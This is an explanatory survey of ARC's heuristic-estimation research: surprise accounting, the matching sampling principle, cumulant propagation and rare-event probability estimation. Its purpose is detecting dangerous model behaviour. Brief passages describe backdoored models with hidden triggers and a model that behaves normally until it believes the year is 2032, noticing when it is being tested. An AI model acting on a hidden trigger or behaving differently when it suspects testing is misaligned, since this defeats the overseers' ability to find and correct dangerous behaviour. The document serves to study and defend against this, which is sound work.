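The paper states the fourth and sixth properties only informally, because it has no exact definition of "irrelevant" or "related". No estimator was known to have all six properties when the paper was written.

Simple heuristic estimators easily produce inconsistent estimates. For example, an estimator might return the midpoint of the proved bounds on a quantity. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The estimator gives each of the four possible combinations of values a probability of 1/2, so the probabilities add up to 2. They should add up to 1, because exactly one combination is true.

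The authors' own best candidate has every property except respect for proofs. It tracks only the correlations that the arguments mention and sets the others to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each average 0 and have variance 1, X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, Y and Z do too, and no argument mentions X and Z. The candidate then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

which is impossible for a square. If X and Z both follow Y that closely, they can't be unrelated. A covariance of 0.81 between them is the natural guess, and it makes the estimate 0.42. So the presumption of independence, applied naively to what nobody has mentioned, can contradict what everyone can prove. The repair is easy here, but for relationships among many variables at once the authors knew of none that avoids an exponential slowdown.

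In 2024 Christiano and colleagues added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it can predict that further arguments will raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. In the example with the digits, the current estimate is 90, so the estimator's prediction of its estimate after receiving the first digit should also be 90.

This is hard to enforce, because an estimator could satisfy it with a special rule for questions about its own output. The researchers also tried requiring the estimator's errors to average out over a known collection of problems. They proved that finding even a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard for one test problem, estimating the average product of correlated normal variables. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast solution. The researchers found approximate versions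 easier in some cases.

### An estimate for the largest-number transformer

ARC tried the idea on a real network in a more modest way, by building an estimator by hand for one model. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) built one for the kind of transformer studied in the compact proofs, trained to output the largest of ten numbers between 1 and 64. His method roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds.

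Wu estimates "soft accuracy", the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. He makes a separate estimate for each possible largest number and then takes a weighted average. For lists whose largest number is 50, for example, he calculates the distribution of attention scores for the 50 and for a typical other number. So far the calculation is exact, except that he summarizes each distribution by the averages of its ten equal slices.

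Wu uses the presumption of independence when he turns scores into attention shares. The share that goes to the 50 depends on all ten scores, and he treats them as independent random draws. They aren't quite independent, if only because his lists never repeat a number.

Next he estimates the points for each possible answer, treating the contributions from the 50, the other nine numbers and the direct path as independent. He also treats the attention that a smaller number gets as independent of what the model copies from it, although both depend on which number it is. A proof would have to bound the error from each of these steps.

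On the fully trained model, Wu's estimate took about three seconds to compute and came to 0.99992, while the true value was 0.99990. The cubic proof of Gross and colleagues guarantees an average of 91.4% for models that handle ten numbers. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the proof counts right answers regardless of the probability the model gives them, and it allows lists with repeats. Even so, the Alignment Research Center considers Wu's estimates much closer to the truth than the proofs' bounds.

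An almost perfect model is an easy test, because a program that always returned 100% would also have come within 0.01 percentage points. Wu made a harder test by adding random noise to every weight, producing 100 damaged models of varying quality. His estimates for these were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Using more than ten slices lowered the estimates, so some of the excess may come from the rounding rather than the independence assumptions. Wu calls himself "somewhat satisfied" and thinks the estimator is clearly doing something right. He says he had few settings to adjust and did not tune the method to improve the match.

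Wu measured the true values by running the models on about 10,000 random lists, so sampling was available here and served as the standard. The estimator also works only for averages. He had no version for a single input, which he would need for anomaly detection experiments.

The cubic proof gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy, whereas Wu's program can return a number above the true accuracy, as it did on average for the damaged models. Its output also has no margin of error. Sampling has a formula for its typical error, but a heuristic estimate doesn't, because the size of the error depends on connections that nobody has pointed out.

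## Surprise accounting: measuring an explanation in bits

Gabriel Wu could tell that his estimate for the largest-number transformer was good because he had also run the model and measured its accuracy. Without that measurement, he would have needed another way to compare heuristic explanations. Proofs have two measures of quality, length and tightness, but these are in different units, so they don't settle whether a proof that guarantees 95% accuracy is better than one that is a sixteenth as long and guarantees 70%. In June 2024, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described a score that puts both measures in bits, which ARC calls surprise accounting.

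The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. A coin that lands heads is worth 1 bit of surprise, ten heads in a row are worth 10 bits, and a certain event is worth none. The score for an explanation is

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

and lower is better. The first term counts how many things about the network had to "work out" for no apparent reason for the explanation to fit it, which is roughly the number of free parameters in the explanation. It corresponds to the length of a proof. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour would be for someone who knew only what the explanation points out, and it corresponds to the tightness of a bound.

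In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano and colleagues suggested an early version, which scores an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the behaviour, minus the explanation's length. They were considering circuits that output 1 on every input. Checking every input proves that a circuit does this, but each check seems to come out right by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it should explain. They considered this proof a valid but bad explanation. They also thought length was too crude a measure, because some steps of an argument are more surprising than others.

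An algorithm can compute such a score for two explanations written in a formal language and keep the better one, without anyone reading either. It can also search for explanations by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to lower a score. Hilton's plan starts with a generic explanation that has adjustable parameters, perhaps a statistical model of the network's activations, and adjusts them to minimize total surprise. He expects that this search will have to run alongside the network's training so that the explanation can account for how training selected the weights, including any backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off).

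### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its one input. The circuit has two halves that take the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates take the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

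With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE. If we treat the 256 outputs as independent, their total surprise is 256 × log₂ 2 = 256 bits.

The simplest observation is that the last gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since the gate could equally well have been an AND. An OR gate outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, so for random inputs it outputs TRUE with probability 0.75. The behaviour now has a surprise of 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits, and the total is 107.25 bits.

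The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each wire into a gate in the top half pairs with one in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate pair with each other, which makes 15 pairs. In the first layer, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate. In every later layer, either both wires have one or neither does. Noticing this adds 1 bit of surprise per pair, or 15 bits in total.

Each first-layer gate in the top half therefore receives two inputs, a and b, while its counterpart in the bottom half receives NOT a and NOT b. If one of these gates is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite. If both are ANDs, the top one outputs TRUE in one of the four input cases, the bottom one in a different case, and both output FALSE in the other two, so they agree half the time, as unrelated outputs would. The same is true of two ORs. Before anyone looks at the gate types,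 the two gates are equally likely to match or differ, so the correlation between their outputs is −0.5 on average, compared with −1 between their inputs. Each of the next two layers halves the correlation again, to −0.25 and then −0.125.

At the final OR gate, a correlation of −0.125 means that the two inputs agree 43.75% of the time. Both are FALSE in half of those cases, or 21.875% of the time, so the gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The surprise given the explanation is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits. Adding the 16 bits already counted gives 107.17 bits, which is hardly an improvement.

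The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this pattern takes 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates. De Morgan's laws state that NOT (a AND b) is the same as (NOT a) OR (NOT b), and applying them gate by gate shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE, and no surprise remains.

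| Facts noticed | Surprise of explanation | Chance of TRUE | Surprise given explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pairing of AND with OR | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

A search that improves an explanation step by step would gain little from using 15 bits to save 15.08, but a different order works better. The search could start by noticing only that the two gates feeding the final OR are of different types, and that their output wires either both have a NOT gate or both lack one. This takes 2 bits to state. For random inputs, an AND outputs TRUE a quarter of the time and an OR three-quarters of the time, so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 13/16. The total falls from 107.25 bits to about 79.7. Doing the same for the next two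 layers back brings it to about 68 and then 66, and noticing the pattern in the first layer of wires completes the explanation and brings the total to 23.

### When to stop looking for a better explanation

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, copying that half, negating the copy with De Morgan's laws, and joining the halves with an OR. If he had chosen the whole circuit by flipping coins, 23 flips would have had to land the right way to produce the same relationship between the halves: 15 for the pairs of wires, 7 for the pairs of gates and 1 for the last gate. The chance of all 23 doing so is about one in 8.4 million. The 23-bit explanation accounts for exactly the selection that went into the circuit, so there is no reason to expect a better one unless his construction was accidentally redundant or some extra pattern arose by chance.

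More generally, Hilton suggests comparing the total surprise of an explanation with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. This is easy for a circuit whose designer can list the choices they made, but for a trained network we would first have to work out how much selection training applied.

The best explanation here was a proof, but in other cases it may not be. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would not expect to do better than treating its output as random.

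The score also shows whether a lookup table can explain a network that has memorized facts. Suppose a network has learned the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions that follow no pattern. A table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. No other explanation does better, so the table is good enough, though giving no explanation at all scores the same. If the questions were instead whether each of 1,000 numbers is even, an explanation could point to the part of the network that checks the last digit. That should take far fewer than 1,000 bits, so the table would be a poor explanation.

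Statisticians use similar scores to choose between models of a dataset. The Bayesian information criterion, divided by a constant to put it in bits, is

(k/2) log₂ n + log₂(1/L)

where k is the number of parameters in the model, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The minimum description length principle similarly favours the model for which the model's description plus the data encoded with its help is shortest.

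When a reader asked Hilton how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, he said the two share a basic idea but solve different problems. If the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs are the dataset, minimum description length picks a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the original circuit as given, and the explanation has to show why that particular circuit behaves as it does.

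### The choice of what counts as surprising

Another reader asked why noticing the OR gate takes only 1 bit, since specifying which of the 15 gates it is would take almost 4 more. Hilton replied that the 1 bit comes from a "reference class", the set of circuits from which one imagines the real one was drawn. In his example, each gate in the class is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire has a NOT gate with probability one half. He called the choice of class somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to formalizing the method. He said a paper then in preparation would discuss this obstacle but not resolve it.

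The choice of reference class can change the numbers a lot. Suppose the class also included XOR gates, which output TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, and all three types were equally common. Noticing that the last gate is an OR would then take log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Two gates would form an AND–OR pair only two times in nine, so each of the seven pairs would take about 2.2 bits. The explanation's total would rise from 23 bits to about 32. That is still far below the alternative's 107 bits, but a change of this size could reverse the order of two explanations with similar scores.

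A badly chosen reference class can make the score meaningless. If the class contains only circuits that always output TRUE, the behaviour has no surprise, and an empty explanation scores best. A person would notice the problem, but an algorithm that only compares totals would not, so someone has to set the reference class before the search starts or find a way to count the choice of class in the score. ARC wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, or that use "subjective" ones corresponding to no precise probability distribution, which would make this harder.

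Other parts of the method are also informal. A reader objected to saying that things work out "for no apparent reason" and suggested counting the facts about the circuit that must hold for the explanation to describe it. Hilton agreed that this is clearer for his example, but said that some facts are redundant. If an explanation already accounts for the output of one part of a circuit, then checking that output in a particular case should add nothing to the total. Nobody has a general rule for finding such redundancies.

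It is also unclear how to measure the surprise of an explanation in a real network. One could use the explanation's length, or how far it moves the predicted activations from the default guess. These measures agree for the Boolean circuit, where every fact is true or false with even odds, but they may differ elsewhere. The second term is also unclear, because the circuit has 256 cases to add up, while a network with real-valued inputs has infinitely many, and the total depends on how many the score includes. In late 2024 the Alignment Research Center itself called surprise accounting an "informal framework with many missing details".

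### Claims that nobody has checked, and rare events

In the circuit example, we already knew the claim was true, because checking it takes only 256 runs. One reader pointed out that in practice, nobody is usually sure of the interesting claims, such as that a model never does something terrible.

Hilton's answer was to start from a weaker claim that sampling can support, find the best explanation for it, and see what else that explanation implies. If sampling had shown only that the circuit outputs TRUE at least 99% of the time, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one. With no explanation, that weaker claim has a surprise of about 241 bits. Anyone with the 23-bit explanation could then deduce that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input. For a model, the starting claim could be that it misbehaves on fewer than one input in a million.

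This works for the circuit because the structure that explains the common cases also determines the others, which may not be true of a large network. Sampling can barely distinguish between very low failure rates, and the score has the same weakness. If a million runs produce no failures, the surprise is about 1.4 bits under an explanation that implies a failure rate of one in a million, and about 0.001 bits under one that implies one in a billion. If the second explanation's extra detail takes more than about 1.4 bits to describe, the first gets the better score, even if the second is right.

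Hilton suggested a remedy modelled on fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job. Researchers would first search for an explanation of the network's overall performance, which should produce a rich account of its behaviour, and then continue the search with a score that concentrates on the rare cases. He said ARC was considering scores other than surprise accounting for this purpose.

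ARC's 2024 overview lists two related problems. The first is "capacity allocation". Explaining every aspect of a large model well will probably be too hard, so the score should reward good explanations only where they matter for the behaviour in question, such as a potential catastrophe. The second is cherry-picking, in which the way an algorithm finds an explanation biases the estimate. A search that kept only facts that lower the estimated risk could produce a falsely reassuring number from true statements, just as using only the fact that primes above 2 are odd makes the twin-prime estimate far too high.

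### Surprise accounting after 2025

Since 2025, ARC has judged an explanation by whether it lets an estimator do as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. Surprise accounting penalized every bit of an explanation's length, whereas the new test caps the length in proportion to the network's size. The estimator's squared error replaces the surprise left over after the explanation.

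Under surprise accounting, an explanation has no advantage if it simply states the answer. The statement "this circuit always outputs TRUE" removes 256 bits of surprise but is itself 256 bits surprising. Under the newer test, an explanation could contain the network's average output as a single number, well within the ceiling. To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, too many for the explanation to list the answers.

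Christiano said in 2026 that ARC no longer seems to need anything like capacity allocation. A network with a trillion parameters should have one explanation, about as large as the network and learned during training, that helps with typical questions. The estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation. But he said that a very specific question, which takes n bits to state, may need another n bits of explanation.

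Researchers still need a way to score explanations. *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a set of research notes on the sampling agenda, includes a conjecture about hard logic problems that requires an "explanation quality measuring machine" to rate an explanation before an estimator uses it.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still starts from surprise. If a network's behaviour is many standard deviations from what an estimator for random networks predicts, ARC assumes that some structure is responsible. Its best guess in 2026 is that an explanation should convey this structure through some form of compression. One candidate is based on an object's "sophistication", roughly the length of the shortest program describing a set of which the object is a typical member. The program captures the structure, and the remaining bits, which pick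 out the object within the set, look random. For the Boolean circuit, the set would be all circuits whose bottom half negates the top half, and the remaining bits would encode Hilton's random choices for the top half.

Sophistication alone does not measure how long the program takes to run. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with the random numbers used in training, fully specifies the finished network, but running it means repeating the training. He suggests the explanation might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls many of these thoughts "half-baked" and says ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

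## Estimators that predict a network's average output without running it

ARC currently tests an explanation by whether it lets an estimator do as well as sampling with the same amount of compute. This test is useful only if networks have explanations that pass it. Neyman and his colleagues conjecture that every network has one, and they call this the matching sampling principle.

### The matching sampling principle

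M_θ denotes a network with architecture M (the arrangement of its layers) and weights θ. For simplicity, suppose its inputs x are strings of bits, all equally likely, and its output is a single number. More realistic inputs, such as pictures of animals, also fit this form if a second network generates them from random bits and we treat the two networks as one.

An estimator G takes the weights θ, an explanation π and a tolerance ε, and returns an estimate of the network's average output, E_x[M_θ(x)]. In the Alignment Research Center's first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights θ has an explanation π that is at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε:

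1. G runs in time O(1/ε² × the time of one run of M_θ).
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var_x[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² random inputs, so with ε = 0.01 the estimator has to match 10,000 runs.

A single estimator has to work for every setting of the weights, and only the explanation, π, may be tailored to them. The explanation's length is limited because ARC wants to update π alongside the weights during training, and an update to π should take no longer than an update to the network. Neyman also thinks this length should be enough, since it would be an extraordinary coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its own size.

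The principle is very broad. If the architecture is a general-purpose computer and θ is a program, a single estimator would have to work for every program with a limited running time, and Neyman shows that such an estimator would also work for every other architecture. Wu and colleagues point out that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of each network's strategy, instead of having them play.

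### Explanations that contain the answer

This version of the principle is too easy to satisfy, because π could contain the network's average output and G would only have to copy it.

ARC closes this loophole by giving the network a second input, c, which it calls the context. For a chatbot, c might be the opening of a conversation and x the rest of it. G also receives c and has to estimate the average output over x for that particular c. The explanation π can depend on the weights but not on c, which a random draw fixes afterwards. The error condition becomes

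E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

If c is 100 bits long, G might have to estimate any of about 10³⁰ different averages. An explanation π with room for a trillion numbers could list only about one in 10¹⁸ of them, so for the others it has to contain something that helps G work out the average from c.

The condition only has to hold on average over c, because ARC considers it too much to require success for every c. For example, the network might run c as a computer program on x. An estimator that succeeded for every c would then have to estimate the average output of any program without an explanation of that program, because π can't depend on c. Since the condition only holds on average, the principle covers typical questions about a network but guarantees nothing about a question that someone chooses on purpose. This fits Christiano's remark that a very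 specific question may need its own additional explanation.

### What counts as mechanistic

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the network's structure, whereas sampling infers the average from examples without explaining why it has that value.

Suppose π contains only a crude argument that the average output is 0. G runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling algorithm would return 1, on the assumption that the 100 inputs are representative. A mechanistic estimator should return

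100/2ⁿ

because it has found 100 inputs with output 1 and has no structural reason to change its guess of 0 for the others. If n is 100, the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

If the network outputs 1 on every input, this estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. Neyman responds that a short explanation of the network's behaviour should then exist, and that G may return 1 only if π contains that explanation. So a mechanistic estimator may run the network, but it needs a reason to treat the inputs it hasn't tried like those it has.

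In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) said that the researchers classify a method by asking whether it ever assumes that unknown reasons carry over from one input to another. He said few borderline cases remain, though the definition isn't precise enough for outsiders to apply. Wu and colleagues' work includes a borderline case. They calculated the average value of a smooth function of one Gaussian variable by evaluating the function at 100 carefully chosen points, and they concede that this is arguably not sample-free.

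Hilton also suggested that "explanation" may be a poor word for π, which is an explanation only in the sense that it lets an algorithm make deductive estimates. He prefers this definition to the earlier one, which was stated in bits of surprise, because it is clear why anyone would want an explanation that satisfies it.

### Why an explanation might be enough to match sampling

Neyman's argument for the principle again uses the circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs. Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives an estimate of 50%. If the difference is too large to be a coincidence, some feature of the circuit must explain it, and π can include a description of that feature.

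An estimator that treats gates as independent can be wrong when they share an input. For example, if the inputs to (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) are independent and equally likely to be true or false, each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so the estimator predicts an average of 1/16. But the circuit is true only when all three inputs are, which happens 1/8 of the time. An explanation that includes the shared input would let the estimator correct this without running the circuit.

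Alternatively, only 10 of the input bits may matter, as in ARC's earlier example, and the circuit may happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The 49% has no explanation beyond chance, so π only has to identify the 10 bits, and G can run the circuit on every combination.

If G has time for only 512 runs, it can use the outputs for half of the combinations and guess 0.5 for each of the others. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. The improvement is modest because the rest of the behaviour has no structure for an explanation to describe. For this reason, ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in every case. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues later reported a counterexample to the stronger conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always strictly beat sampling.

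ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. This hope is based on examples such as the catastrophe detector with three independent conditions, and does not follow from the principle. The argument about the circuit is also informal, and assumes that any pattern too strong to be a coincidence has an explanation no longer than the network, and that an algorithm can use this explanation within the time limit.

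### Half-spaces and other random products

ARC started with problems that have no trained weights, so they need no explanation. The first was to estimate how often a random vector in n dimensions makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with each of k other random vectors. This is also the probability that all k neurons in a random one-layer ReLU network are active.

The estimator processes the k vectors one at a time. It maintains a polynomial that approximates the function "1 if x has passed every test so far, otherwise 0". For each new vector, it multiplies the polynomial by the new test, then keeps only the low-degree terms. Finally, it calculates the polynomial's average exactly.

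ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* calls methods of this kind deduction–projection estimators. They alternate between a step that carries the calculation forward and a step that simplifies the result before it grows too large. Similar methods estimate the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random table of zeros and ones. According to ARC, they roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, except on permanents, where they fall further behind.

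### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main estimator for neural networks is cumulant propagation, a deduction–projection estimator that Christiano, Neyman and Xu introduced in 2022. It describes all inputs at once by passing summary statistics of the activations through the network, whereas sampling runs the network on individual inputs.

The statistics are cumulants of the activations. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. For a single activation, the third cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. In a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

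The algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K. With K = 2, it tracks a list of means, μ, and a table of variances and covariances, Σ. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, all the means start at 0, all the variances at 1 and all the covariances at 0. The algorithm then repeats two steps for each layer.

The estimator first accounts for the weights W. If the activations have mean μ and covariance Σ, multiplying them by W gives values with mean exactly Wμ and covariance exactly WΣWᵀ.

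Next, the algorithm accounts for the ReLU function by treating the values as Gaussian with the means and covariances it just calculated. If a Gaussian value has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average after ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. There are similar formulas for other means and for the variances. To update the covariance between two neurons, the algorithm multiplies it by each neuron's probability of being active. For two neurons with mean 0, these multiply to 1/4, so a covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.025. The exact value for Gaussian inputs with variance 1 is 0.0258.

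After the last layer, the algorithm returns the mean of each output. For a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the full calculation takes about as much arithmetic as running the network 700 times.

### A worked example with two inputs

Suppose a network has two inputs, z₁ and z₂, which are independent standard normal variables. The first layer applies ReLU to each of them. The second subtracts one result from the other to get

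y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

and applies ReLU again. We want the average of ReLU(y).

Each of the two terms in y has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341, so y has mean 0 and a variance of about 0.682. Its standard deviation is about 0.826. If we treat y as Gaussian, the estimate is

E[ReLU(y)] ≈ 0.826/√(2π) ≈ 0.329

The true average is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, which we can find by considering the signs of the inputs. When z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative, y equals z₁, and these cases contribute 0.199 to the average. When both are positive, y equals z₁ − z₂, and the cases where this difference is positive contribute 0.083. In all other cases, ReLU(y) is zero.

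The estimate is about 0.047 too high because y is not Gaussian. For example, y is exactly 0 a quarter of the time, when both inputs are negative. Random sampling would need only about 117 runs to get a typical error of the same size.

Tracking more cumulants reduces the error. The third cumulant of y is zero because y is symmetric, but the fourth is about 0.56. Correcting for it lowers the estimate to 0.313, which is as accurate as averaging about 276 samples.

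A wider network reduces the error much more. Suppose y is the sum of 128 such differences, each with its own pair of inputs, divided by √128 to keep the variance at 0.682. Because the terms are independent, y is close to Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and its fourth cumulant is 1/128 of its previous value. The Gaussian estimate is wrong by about 0.00013, and sampling would need about 14 million runs to match it.

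In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions. These contributions aren't quite independent, and their weights don't balance exactly, but their sum is still close to Gaussian. The wider the layers, the smaller the algorithm's error from ignoring the higher cumulants.

### What Wu and colleagues proved

Wu and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a guaranteed rate of improvement. They consider networks with L hidden layers of n neurons each. They draw every weight independently from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, a standard way to set weights before training, and draw the inputs from a standard Gaussian. The algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate the network's average output over these inputs.

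Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to achieve a mean squared error of order ε². Each run takes on the order of n² operations, so the total is n²/ε². The two theorems compare cumulant propagation with this figure:

- For every tolerance ε that the conditions below allow, there is an estimator with a mean squared error of O(ε²) that runs in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling.
- If ε² is also at most of order 1/n², there is one that runs in time O(n/ε²), which is faster by a factor of n.

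Both theorems apply in the limit of large width n, with the number of hidden layers fixed. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, although the researchers believe they could extend the proofs with more work. The tolerance can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The error is averaged over random weights, so it could be larger for a particular network.

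The factor of n comes from how fast the error falls as the algorithm tracks more cumulants. Tracking them up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ and takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. If the required error is slightly below 1/n², the algorithm needs K = 3, which takes about n⁴ operations. Sampling takes about as many, since it needs n² runs of the network at n² operations each. The faster algorithm stores the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form, which reduces this to about n³ operations without changing the estimate. Because of the condition on ε, the gain is guaranteed only when sampling would need at least on the order of n² runs, or about 65,000 for a width of 256.

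The algorithm calculates cumulants more precisely when they involve the same neuron more than once, because the variance of a single neuron does not shrink as the network gets wider, while the covariance between two different neurons does (it is typically about 1/√n). For odd K, the algorithm also tracks one extra number that summarizes some of the cumulants of order K + 1. When Wu and colleagues removed these two adjustments, the error no longer decreased with width. The general method had existed since 2022, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes the adjustments to the decision to compete with sampling.

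### How the estimators performed

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They used K from 1 to 4 and five random seeds for each setting. To find the true averages, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

For networks with 4 hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same error. With 2 hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Replacing ReLU with other common activation functions gave similar results.

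Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain random sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10, so random sampling is not the strongest baseline.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithms often did worse than sampling, though they still did better with 2 hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the worse results largely to a small part of the calculation that they implemented inefficiently in Python, and they expect better code to close most of the gap.

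Cumulant propagation did poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. Its error also grows with depth, while the error of sampling does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers of width n, the mean squared error is at most about (L/n)ᴷ times a constant that depends on K. If so, going from 4 to 32 hidden layers at the same width could multiply the error by 512 for K = 3.

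According to AIcrowd, the first phase of ARC's public contest used networks with a width of 256 and a depth of 32. Hilton and colleagues had predicted that the best algorithms would not use sampling at all, but they allowed any method. A contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), summarized the published entries with a language model's help in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. The leading published methods ran the network on carefully chosen inputs and used the weights to skip unnecessary arithmetic. In one team's comparison, random inputs gave 2.36 times the squared error of a well-chosen set.

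The same team also built a mechanistic estimator that tracked a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants. On the team's own test networks, it reduced the squared error by 77% compared with ordinary cumulant propagation at K = 3, but the error was still about eight times that of the method with chosen inputs. The team's best entry combined the two approaches, using a mechanistic estimate of the first nine layers to correct the sampled average, which reduced the final error by about 18%. These are the contestants' own figures, which jamesrahenry compiled before the organizers announced results on unseen networks.

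They don't contradict the theorems, which don't cover a network whose depth is an eighth of its width. The second phase used networks with a width of 1,024 and a depth of 16. That makes the ratio of depth to width 1/64, the same as in the experiments where cumulant propagation beat sampling by up to a factor of 100.

### Estimating the probability of rare events

ARC wants such estimators mainly for low probability estimation, which means estimating how often something happens when it is too rare to appear in any feasible number of runs. Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it newspaper articles with false dates, but an intelligent model might notice inconsistencies and realize it was being tested.

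One suggestion is for testers to randomize the details they can't fake, such as the president's name, so that some combination might pass the model's checks. An estimator could then find, for example, that three neurons each check one detail and that the model would misbehave if all three were active. It could include this possibility in its estimate even if nobody found an input that activated all three.

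The first experiments on low probability estimation, in 2024, were much simpler. Hilton and Gabriel Wu used transformer language models with one, two and four layers and roughly a million weights. The inputs were sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn independently of the others. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token, such as "tree", as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which the probability of this was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about a billion times, though at the lowest probabilities the event would be expected only once or twice in that many runs.

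The first method fitted a Gaussian distribution to the model's final activations, but it described the extremes poorly. The best method that used the model's internals was quadratic logit decomposition. It runs the model on n inputs, splits the final activations for each into two parts, and treats the parts as independent. It can then combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other, which gives n² artificial examples. For 100,000 inputs, that is 10 billion examples, and a sorting method avoids checking them one by one.

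The main competitor was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and weights each result to correct for the change. One version made tokens more likely if they seemed to push the model toward the event. Another moved from input to input by replacing one token at a time.

Both versions of importance sampling outperformed quadratic logit decomposition, which outperformed plain sampling. Hilton acknowledged that his team had not shown that mechanistic methods do better on realistic transformers. Quadratic logit decomposition is also a weak test of such methods, because it needs samples and applies only to the last layer. ARC went back to simpler networks, which led to the work on random MLPs.

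Wu and colleagues returned to rare events in 2026. In random networks of width 256, they replaced the ReLUs in the last of the four hidden layers with a threshold, so that each neuron in that layer outputs 1 if its value is above 3 and 0 otherwise. A neuron's average output is then the probability that its value exceeds 3. They compared cumulant propagation at K = 3 with sampling on a similar budget, which allowed 5,695 runs.

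With that many runs, sampling is of little use for probabilities below about one in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it remained better than all the alternatives down to about one in 57 million. Below that, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

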